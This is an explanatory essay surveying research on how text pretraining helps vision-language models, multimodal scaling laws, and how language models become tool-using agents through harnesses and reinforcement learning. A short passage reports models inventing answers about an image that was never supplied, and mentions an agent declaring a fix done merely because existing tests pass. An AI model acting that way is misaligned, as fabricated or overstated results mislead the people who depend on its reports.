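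To see which kinds of text helped, Han and colleagues trained 16 models on one source each, such as law, code or food. Models did best on the vision-centric tasks when trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on subjects full of visual description, such as the arts and food. When the researchers varied the mixture of text, they found that a little text describing visible things was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding more code, mathematics and science kept raising scores until these subjects made up about 75% of the mixture.

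They argue that text training helps a model with vision in two separate ways. The model learns to reason, mainly from code, mathematics and science. It also gets a weaker head start in perception, which seems to come from training on a wide range of text. For example, the model trained on general web text was best at spotting small and medium-sized objects. In their view, perception depends more on the encoder and the visual training than on the text.

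The best evidence for this comes from tests with three different encoders. Adding reasoning text improved scores on reasoning-heavy tasks in almost the same way with each encoder, while perception scores followed no consistent pattern.

Another experiment is less convincing. When the researchers removed examples from the visual training, scores on general questions and on text and charts fell most without the perception examples and less without the reasoning examples. But there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning ones, so removing the perception examples took away three times as much data.

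The text mixture also had little effect. Across 30 mixtures of reasoning and visual text, the average score ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and chance could account for some of the differences because the researchers used one random seed. When they asked for explanations as well as answers, going from no code to all code in the text made the explanations six times longer. A second language model judged 9.5% of them to be sound, up from 4.5%.

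In the longest runs, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, one with a text mixture chosen for language tasks and the other with a mixture containing more code and mathematics. They used more visual data for these two models, with 2.5 million captioned images and 7 million instruction examples. The table also includes versions with an extra "blind" stage of training.

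| Text mixture | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for language | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| More code and maths | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| Chosen for language, plus blind stage | 48.2 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| More code and maths, plus blind stage | 50.9 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 47.3 | 39.6 |

The mixture with more code and mathematics did better in every group. Scores rose by 2.7 points on general questions, 2.1 on text and charts, 0.7 on knowledge questions and 0.3 on vision-centric questions. If reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning, the knowledge and vision-centric questions should have gained the most, but they gained the least. The model with more code and mathematics was also better at predicting text, so it may simply have been a better language model. The experiments support the claim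 that text training helps with visual tasks, but they give weaker support to the claim that models learn reasoning from text and perception from images.

Han and colleagues note that their results may not apply to systems that learn from text and images together from the start, where it is hard to tell what came from the text. They also tested only still images and didn't check whether stereotypes in the text affect how the finished system interprets pictures.

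### Answering without the image

In the blind stage, the model trained on the questions and answers from the visual training without the pictures. Adding this stage before the normal visual training raised the average score by 0.9 points for both models, which is most of the 1.3 points gained from the better text mixture. Scores rose most on knowledge questions, by about 2 points, and fell on text and charts. That is what one would expect if the model had become better at guessing, since it could guess which planet in a diagram is the largest but not the total on a receipt.

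The blind stage may also help in a legitimate way, by teaching the model the format of the questions before it handles images. The researchers advise against making this stage standard practice, because a model should point out that an image is missing rather than invent an answer.

Stronger models had the same fault. Han and colleagues gave various models two multiple-choice questions about an image but left out the image. GPT-5 chose "a person's arm" for the first. For the second, Claude Opus 4.1 chose the street and described its buildings and trees. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it couldn't see an image. Two questions can't show how common this is, and these models are from 2025. But a good score on questions about pictures is evidence that a model can see only if the same model does clearly worse without the pictures.

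### Text-trained weights without an encoder

In all these systems, a separate encoder processes the image before the language model does. Verma and Pilanci (2025) used no separate encoder in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*. They replaced GPT-2's token table with a new layer that turns image patches directly into vectors, and added a classifier at the end to choose one of ten labels.

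They also adjusted GPT-2 itself, using a method called LoRA that adds a small correction to some of the weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs):

$$W' = W + \alpha AB.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, while $W$ and the constant $\alpha$ stay fixed. If $W$ has 768 rows and columns, as in the smallest GPT-2, it contains about 590,000 numbers. In this study, the short side of $A$ and $B$ is 8 numbers long, so the correction for a $W$ of that size needs only about 12,000 numbers.

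On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of things like frogs and lorries, the smallest GPT-2 got 76.6% right and a larger one got 78.4%. Without LoRA, GPT-2 got 72.1%. An image network trained from scratch got 80.1%, but it had over 60 times as many trained parameters as the larger GPT-2. On recordings of everyday sounds, GPT-2 scored between 41% and 44%, depending on its size, while a sound network trained from scratch scored 40%.

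So parameters learned by predicting text can help sort pictures and sounds. The title still overstates the result, because the model learned from 50,000 labelled photographs, not just by reading. Verma and Pilanci also didn't try the same set-up with random numbers in place of GPT-2's weights, which would have shown how much the text training contributed.

All three studies began with a text-trained model, and all three then had to train something on images:

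| Study | Text model | Separate vision encoder | Trained to connect the text model to images | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-J, frozen | Yes, frozen | One linear map | About 3 million captioned images |
| Han and colleagues, standard set-up | Their own, 340 million to 13 billion parameters | Yes | Connector, then the combined system | 1 million captioned images and 2 million instruction examples |
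| Verma and Pilanci, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2, with LoRA | No | Patch layer, LoRA and classifier | 50,000 labelled photographs |

### How much visual training does it take?

Not much, compared with the text. In Han's standard set-up, 3 million images at 576 tokens each come to about 1.7 billion image tokens, or 6% of the 30 billion text tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter models, which trained on about 7.5 million images, the figure is 4.3 billion, or 0.4% of the trillion text tokens. By the formula $C \approx 6ND$, that is roughly $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP for the images and $4\times10^{22}$ for the text. (This ignores the words in the captions and questions.)

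That understates the training needed to interpret images, because the encoder had already been trained separately. OpenAI trained the CLIP encoder on 400 million captioned images, for instance. The systems that needed so little visual training also weren't very good. The best 7-billion-parameter model averaged under 40%, even though many of the questions were multiple choice.

More text is a poor substitute for images. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, estimate that a token of ordinary text is worth only 0.013 of a token of image-and-caption data for learning to caption images. At that rate it takes about 77 text tokens to replace one. (They measured this in a model with 300 million parameters and a pretrained encoder.)

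### Training on images from the start

Adding images to a finished text model is called late fusion, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that most models that combine vision and language use it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that a small connector between two frozen networks is easy to train, but the encoder can't adapt to the language model, which limits how well the two work together. The alternative, early fusion, mixes text and images from the beginning of training.

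*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Meta, 2026) compared models that started training on visual data at different points. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens in total. One trained on an even mixture of language and visual data throughout, while others trained on between 200 and 800 billion tokens of text first. The later the visual data was introduced, the worse the model did on most visual tests. But because the total was fixed, models that started on visual data later also trained on less of it, about 100 billion tokens for the latest start compared with 500 billion for the earliest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

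A follow-up experiment avoids that problem. The researchers took models trained on different amounts of text and trained each one further on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models that had first been trained on more text placed less attention on the image tokens, and the parts of the network reserved for images were less active. The researchers call this "vision laziness". It suggests that a model trained on more text learns to rely on information from that earlier training. But the researchers measured activity inside the network, not how well it answered questions about pictures.

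Early fusion models can still use an encoder. The Meta models trained on images from the first step and used a frozen encoder by default. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared systems with an encoder to systems that pass patches almost directly into the language model. Systems with an encoder did better on image data at every scale they tested, though the researchers expect the others to catch up at around $10^{22}$ FLOP, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute.

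A model without an encoder can abruptly get better at using images. In one case, the loss on image data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Over the same period, the share of attention going to image tokens in one layer of the network rose from 22% to 65%. Chen and colleagues suggest that image tokens receive little attention at first because they are useless, and that they hardly improve without attention because only the text counts towards the loss. They think learning speeds up once the tokens become slightly useful. The improvement happened during training on images, not because a text model had become large enough.

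### How today's models are built

Little is publicly known about how the leading commercial models were trained on images. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the training details in Google's 14-page model card as the usual variety of data sources and typical methods, which doesn't reveal when images were introduced or how many were used. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists an earlier version of Gemini among the models that learned from images from the start, along with Meta's Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These labels are used loosely, though, since *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* cites a 2026 Kimi model as an example of late fusion.

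Companies that release their models' weights usually reveal more. In June 2026 Google released Gemma 4 12B, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes as unified and encoder-free. Other Gemma 4 models have separate vision encoders with 150 or 550 million parameters, according to Google's *Gemma 4 12B* developer guide.

Vision encoders are still common. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Pixtral families, all of which have a vision encoder that feeds image tokens to a language model. They gave each model the same questions as text and as pictures of that text. On the GSM8K maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 94% right as text and 31% as pictures. When it first transcribed the picture and then answered from its transcript, it got 95%, so it could read the questions. InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast,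 scored 95% in both formats.

Sun's team attributed most of the gap to models skipping their reasoning steps when a question arrives as an image, with answers 5 to 19 times shorter. Changing the font also shifted some scores by up to 47 percentage points. The team then paired some of the models' own worked solutions to the text questions with images of the same questions, and trained the models on the pairs. Scores on the images rose to match or exceed the scores on text, with no change to the models' design.

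## Is there a scale at which text and images start to help each other?

Suppose a developer has a collection of text and a collection of images, and can train either one model on both or two models of the same size on one collection each. The modalities are said to compete if the joint model predicts text and images worse than the separate models do, and to have synergy if it predicts them better.

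The joint model has half as many parameters for the same data, so learning about images may crowd out some of what it learns about text. But captions and photographs describe the same world, and what a model learns about dogs from one may help with the other. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed that text and images compete at small scales and help each other at large ones, and that the scale at which this changes is predictable.

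### The competition barrier

They turned seven kinds of data into tokens, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings, and ran more than 250 experiments. For a single modality $i$, the loss followed the usual kind of scaling law:

$$L(N,D_i) = E_i + \frac{A_i}{N^{\alpha_i}} + \frac{B_i}{D_i^{\beta_i}}.$$

$E_i$ is the floor, the next term is the cost of having a finite model and the last is the cost of having finite data. They then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, mixed half and half, and fitted

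$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

The first term is the average loss of the two specialists. $C_{ij}$ is the most the modalities can help each other through the information they share, and it stays the same at every scale. The last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. The competition barrier is the point where competition has shrunk to $C_{ij}$.

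As an example with invented numbers, suppose the benefit is 0.1 nats and the competition is $0.2/\sqrt{N} + 0.5/\sqrt{D}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, both in billions. With 100 billion tokens, the data part of the competition is 0.05.

| Parameters | Competition | Joint model's loss compared with the specialists' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.15 higher |
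| 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.05 higher |
| 16 billion | 0.10 | the same |
| 64 billion | 0.075 | 0.025 lower |

The model size needed to pass the barrier depends on the amount of training data. The barrier is at 16 billion parameters, but it would drop to about 7 billion with 400 billion tokens. With only 25 billion tokens, the data part alone would be 0.1, so no model would pass the barrier, however large.

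The gap between the joint model and the specialists also shrinks smoothly, reaching zero at the barrier and then reversing. The formula guarantees that the curves cross somewhere if $C_{ij}$ is positive and the competition terms shrink towards zero, so a good fit suggests where the barrier is but is weaker evidence that one exists.

This threshold applies only to models trained on both text and images. A text-only model can't cross it by training on more text, and finding the threshold would not show that text training alone can enable a model to understand images.

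### The test with speech and text

Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for the point on the barrier that requires the least training compute, $6ND$. For speech and text, they found it at $N = 28.35$ billion parameters and $D = 45.12$ billion tokens. Training at that point takes about $7.7\times10^{21}$ FLOP, a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute.

They tested this by training models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both, using 50 billion tokens for the largest. They report that the 30-billion-parameter joint model crossed the barrier, as predicted. (They plot the specialists' average loss divided by the joint model's, and describe success as a ratio below 1. It should be above 1, so either the formula or the description is upside down.)

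The prediction is impressive, but the next-largest model was less than a tenth of the size, so a crossing at 10 billion parameters would have looked much the same. The test also didn't cover images. I wouldn't expect the number for speech to apply to them, because speech and text are both language, and in the single-modality fits, a tenfold increase in parameters cut the model-size term by about half for speech but only a quarter for images.

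### Hundreds of image-and-text models

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on captioned images, web pages that mix text with pictures, and plain text. The models had 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, those used to process a given token. Loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.049}$, where $C$ is now training compute, compared with an exponent of $-0.048$ for GPT-3. Their formula predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6% on average.

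So adding images to the training data doesn't seem to disturb the smooth scaling of text models. But Shukor and colleagues didn't compare the joint models with matching specialists, so their curves don't show whether text and images help each other or compete.

They tested how much a head start in text helps by comparing models trained from scratch with models that began from a text model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens. On plain text and mixed web pages, catching up could take up to a trillion.

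### Do images help with text?

Studies that make the comparison disagree. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a small synergy at $10^{21}$ FLOP, well below the barrier predicted for speech. Its joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better. The difference in loss is only about 0.02 nats. The joint model also produced better pictures than a model trained only to make pictures.

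The result on text reversed with a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The joint model then scored 12.3 and the text-only model 12.0.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. If a fraction $h$ of the training tokens come from image data and the rest from text, their fitted law for text is

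$$L_{\text{text}} = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{-0.46h})^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{-0.56h})^{0.34}},$$

where $D$ counts only the text tokens. For a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the text loss is what one would expect from a text-only model with 4% fewer parameters and 5% less text. This cost shrinks as the model and the data grow, but it never becomes a benefit, so for text there is no barrier to cross. The disagreement with Aghajanyan and colleagues is partly about the choice of formula, since one includes a constant benefit and the other doesn't.

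Whether images help can also depend on whether a developer is short of text or of computing power. According to the fitted curves in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a model that gets one image-data token for every ten text tokens needs about 5% less compute on text to match a text-only model's loss. But the images use compute too, so the total is 4.7% higher. With three image-data tokens for every ten text tokens, the model needs 10% less compute on text but 16.9% more overall.

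The same study has the best evidence that training on images helps more with text as models grow. It tested models on mazes and maps described entirely in words. Training on images made little difference at 71 and 128 million active parameters, but its benefit then grew with model size up to 3 billion, the largest size tested. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed, so the benefit seems to be specific to spatial reasoning.

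Some of the harm to text may come from captions rather than pictures. Tong and colleagues found that adding video without text left perplexity on web text about the same or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it worse. They suspect this is because captions are written differently from ordinary web pages.

### Does text help with images?

The evidence that text helps with images is stronger. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Meta's researchers kept the visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. As the text increased, the models got better at all four groups of questions about images and at generating images.

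Models with more text may have done better partly because they also trained for longer, and partly because answering questions about a picture takes some skill with language. But text also lowered the loss on images generated without any prompt, where there was nothing to read. Tong and colleagues compared models trained on the same total number of tokens. One trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion of ordinary text beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

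Learning to generate images helped other abilities much less. When Meta's researchers added up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data to a fixed amount of text or captioning data, scores on language and on questions about images fluctuated only slightly.

They looked at this more closely with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, removing one concept at a time from part of the training. Models that had learned to recognise yellow objects but had never been asked to draw one couldn't do so, and models that had only learned to draw them couldn't recognise them. Learning to recognise spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects did help models draw them. Only counting transferred from drawing to recognition, and only a little. However, models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to recognise it faster once they were given examples.

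This lopsidedness is useful when choosing the mix of training data. In models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers cut image generation from 25% of the training data to 5% and replaced it with text. Average scores on questions about images rose from 41.4% to 43.1%, and the models followed prompts for pictures slightly better, even with a fifth as much image-generation data.

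Khandelwal and colleagues agree that text helps a model understand images, but they found that it makes generating images harder. Some of the difference from Meta's results may arise because their models generate images as a series of tokens, while Meta's gradually remove noise from a whole image. For understanding, their scaling law allows for a model size above which text helps more than it hurts. Text lets a model learn more from the same image data but takes up some of its capacity, and this drawback shrinks as the model grows. They don't estimate how large the model would have to be.

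### Synergy without a change of scale

In another experiment, Meta trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images. Compared with a text-only model, text perplexity was 0.075 worse when the images were photographs and 0.211 better when they were plain coloured backgrounds.

A blank blue square can't teach a model what dogs or harbours look like, so the improvement in text loss must have had another cause. A lower text loss is therefore not enough to show that a model has connected text with images.

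The network's design also mattered. The improvement of 0.211 came from a network with separate feed-forward layers for text and images. Feed-forward layers, unlike attention, process each token on its own. When text and images shared all the layers, the same data made text perplexity 0.272 worse. The separate layers raise the total from 1.5 billion parameters to about 2.3 billion, but each token still passes through only 1.5 billion. So changing how the parameters were shared was enough to make text and images help each other instead of competing. The researchers say the balance might shift again in models with more than a trillion parameters, which they haven't tested.

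### A threshold in matched examples

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, did find a sudden threshold, but in the number of matched examples rather than the size of the model. They trained small networks on pictures and recordings of four digits. The networks had to report the first digit from the picture, the second from the recording and the third from either. The fourth answer required both sources, because it was the last digit of the sum of the picture's fourth digit and the recording's fourth digit. For example, a 7 in the picture and a 5 in the recording gave 2.

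Unmatched pictures and recordings helped with the first three answers if the network also had some matched pairs, but they never helped with the fourth, the sum. Accuracy on the sum began to rise above chance only once the network had at least about 2,900 matched pairs and had seen them often enough.

A larger model, with 210 million parameters, had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true. It also needed matched examples, typically about 2,550, but the number varied between runs, and some runs never did better than guessing. Luck played a similar part in the repeated training runs on addition.

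Ma and Narayanan included the threshold in a new scaling law. The best version had an average error of 3.2% when predicting results with fully matched data, compared with 10.4% for the best adaptation of an earlier law. They tried 16 versions, so some of that advantage may come from selecting the best one.

This suggests that extra text can't replace matched examples for a task that depends on combining a picture with a sentence. But these were small models choosing among fixed answers, and the experiments didn't include models that learn by predicting text, so we can't use the figure of a few thousand pairs to estimate how many a large language model would need.

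## How does a system that predicts text come to act on its own?

A model trained on text, images or both is a file of parameters that does nothing until somebody starts a program to run it. The program feeds the model some tokens, uses the model's probabilities to pick the next one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The parameters stay the same throughout, so the model's only record of what has happened is the text.

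Making the model larger doesn't change any of this, but it does improve the predictions. Much of the text that a model learns to predict was written by people trying to get something done.

### Predicting people who have goals

People write to sell a sofa, win an argument or get a refund. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicts better if it can infer such purposes from the text. For example, if an essay claims that plants have feelings, knowing what else a person with that opinion would say helps more in predicting the next paragraph than knowing facts about plants.

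Andreas describes writing in three steps. An author has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$, and produces some text $U$:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I).$$

The training data contains only text ($U$). But a writer's beliefs and desires shape the whole document, so a model that infers them from the first half has a better chance of predicting the second half.

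Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of claims, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. The articles weren't labeled by kind of author, but Andreas could identify the kind with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When he set that state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote that kind's claims 89% of the time. Because the network as a whole had no consistent opinions, Andreas says it can imitate an agent but doesn't call it one.

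Some evidence comes from real text too. On a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. With the ordinary prompt, larger models did worse, presumably because they were better at predicting the popular mistake. Scale makes a model better at imitating people in general, and the prompt affects which people it imitates.

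This is still a long way from carrying out a plan. Andreas thought that the models of 2022 lacked ways to form long-term memories and solve planning problems, and that bigger versions of the same design wouldn't supply all of them. People often describe a base model as a simulator and say that the goals belong to the characters in its text. Given an empty page, a base model might produce a recipe, a court judgment or the diary of someone plotting revenge, but it wouldn't pursue the revenge after the diary ended.

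### Giving the model a steady role

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. Someone pastes the customer's complaint into a base model. The model may well continue with a second customer making the same complaint, since that is what often follows a complaint on the web. It may have learned from thousands of similar bugs, but nothing in the text indicates that a fix should come next.

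Instruction training teaches the model to usually continue a request with a helpful answer. Developers first train it on requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. This is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use people's judgements of its answers to make the preferred kinds more likely. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) calls this second step preference alignment, and describes how developers now add reinforcement learning to build abilities directly. The essay *Janus Simulators* discusses the idea that ChatGPT is still a simulator, playing the single character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

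The assistant might reply that the shop's code probably checks for a total greater than 50, when it should check for 50 or more. The knowledge behind that guess comes mostly from text prediction, and a larger model is more likely to have it. The model learned to answer questions through the additional training. But it hasn't seen the shop's code and can't change it.

### A loop with tools

To let a model act, engineers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic language model as the model plus this harness, which writes the prompts, carries out requests for tools and keeps track of the task. With the delivery bug, the loop might go like this:

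1. The harness gives the model the complaint, some instructions and a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running the shop's tests.
2. The model writes a request to run the tests, in a format that the harness recognises. The harness runs them and adds the results to the text. All 40 pass, because nobody wrote a test for an order of exactly £50.
3. The model asks for the delivery code, and the harness adds it to the text. One line gives free delivery if the total is greater than 50.
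4. The model writes a test for a £50 order. The harness runs it and it fails, which confirms the bug.
5. The model asks for "greater than" to become "greater than or equal to". The harness makes the change and runs the tests again, and all 41 pass.
6. The model writes a summary with no request for a tool, and the harness stops.

The model still only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, and the growing record of requests and results serves as its memory. Scale helps the model choose what to do next. A weaker model might edit the wrong line, or declare success at step 2 because all the tests passed.

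Models can learn to use tools partly through text prediction. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes *Toolformer*, an early method that had a model insert tool requests into its own training text and kept only the requests that made the text easier to predict.

In the spring of 2023, programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI put OpenAI's models into loops of this kind. A user typed in a goal, and the program had the model write a list of subtasks, attempt them and add new ones. The programs drew a lot of attention, but on long tasks they tended to repeat themselves or lose track of what they were doing. Running a large model in a loop was therefore not enough for long tasks, even with some of the best models of the time.

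A harness can still make a big difference. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave eight base models a light harness, with a simple prompt and a tolerant way of reading the models' tool requests. On BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 6% to 16%, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. On ACEBench, another test, where base models already did well, the harness made almost no difference.

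### Practice on tasks that software can check

Reinforcement learning gives the agent practice. Developers collect many tasks with an automatic check, such as broken programs with tests, and reward each successful attempt with a 1 and each failure with a 0. A common method called GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, a score of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

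Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts fix the bug, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 0.8% chance. Scale can therefore matter a great deal, because a better base model succeeds by luck more often, which gives the training something to reinforce.

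*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 attempts by an agent before this training with 100 afterwards. The share of tool requests that went to a general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the agent used tools designed for the job more often. With a different harness, the trained agent was better at recovering from failed commands and at checking its own edits. Recovery was still its weakest skill, and the researchers suspect that reinforcement learning alone may not fix that.

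### Does this training create abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, text prediction largely sets the limit on what an agent can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ each time,

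$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on a test at each attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the test on average and the base model 5%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the trained model can never get past 50%, while the base model overtakes it after about 14 attempts per problem and reaches 99% after 100.

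Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on a maths test than its trained version. During another training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The trained models' solutions were also likely outputs of their base models. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions let a model solve problems that its base version couldn't.

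With hundreds of attempts, though, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue's team read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of them. The sample was small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and argues on that basis that the training encourages correct reasoning.

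*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) strengthens Yue's case. Its method uses extra inference compute to choose better outputs from the base model, without training it further. On the kinds of task used for reinforcement learning, the method nearly matched the reinforcement-trained model's first attempts, and it did better on some other kinds.

### New skills from old ones

Other experiments have produced abilities that the base model did not seem to have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues show in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn new skills through reinforcement learning by combining old ones. The ability to combine skills carried over to other tasks if the model already knew their basic steps. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this result.

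It is hard to know what a large model has already learned from the web, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a small artificial task in which they could check every step. A network learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, then had to shrink a long string to one letter. Before reinforcement learning, it failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a".

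The merged steps were new, but the test favoured them. The hardest problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit within the 256-token limit, so the base model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it simplified logic circuits.

Models seem limited in how far they can go beyond their old skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model could learn to chain three to five problems together if its earlier training had included chains of two. Without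 those examples it didn't improve, even though it could solve the individual problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the practice problems (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). They trained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that took two to ten operations. Practising on more problems of this kind raised the models' first-attempt scores, but not their scores when given 128 attempts. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, also raised the 128-attempt scores, including on problems with up to 20 operations.

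GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, needs some successes to reinforce. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests checking in advance whether a model can perform each step of a task and whether it ever completes the whole task. In experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but didn't improve through reinforcement learning because they never produced a full solution. A modest amount of training on examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start improving.

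Whether further training creates new abilities depends partly on what counts as new. A model that can already read code, write tests and edit files may learn to combine these skills into a way of fixing bugs that it would almost never have found by chance. There is much less evidence that a model can learn this way without the individual skills.

### The same dispute about agents

Agents might be different, because they get new information as they work. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps create abilities when it is combined with search, interaction or new information. Yue's team also suggested that interaction over several turns might overcome the limit they found.

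Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches solved 73. The reinforcement-learning version solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage over the imitation version is more convincing, since it solved nine questions that the imitation version didn't and missed only one that the imitation version solved. Most of the improvement came from using the search results better, not from searching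 for different things.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. But the trained agents didn't make better decisions at each step. When both faced the same situation, the trained agent chose the better action only 47% of the time on a programming task and 43% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, these figures rose to 67% and 66%. After such a mistake, the trained agent finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

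Agents can recover from mistakes only if they have time, and the trained agents lost much of their advantage when the researchers allowed fewer turns. The ability to recover also helps little when a mistake can't be undone, such as deleting the shop's order records.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the base model could plausibly take each of the trained agent's steps but would rarely take them all in sequence, because the probabilities of the steps multiply over a long task. Their probability measurements fit this explanation, but they compare single actions with whole runs that include the agent's written reasoning, so changes in writing style may account for part of the difference.

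Oh and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from 14 pairs of base and trained models on three agent tests. The base models had the light harness and the trained models used each test's standard set-up. The trained models usually did better with few attempts, but the base models often overtook them with more. For Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 128 attempts per task gave these results:

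| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
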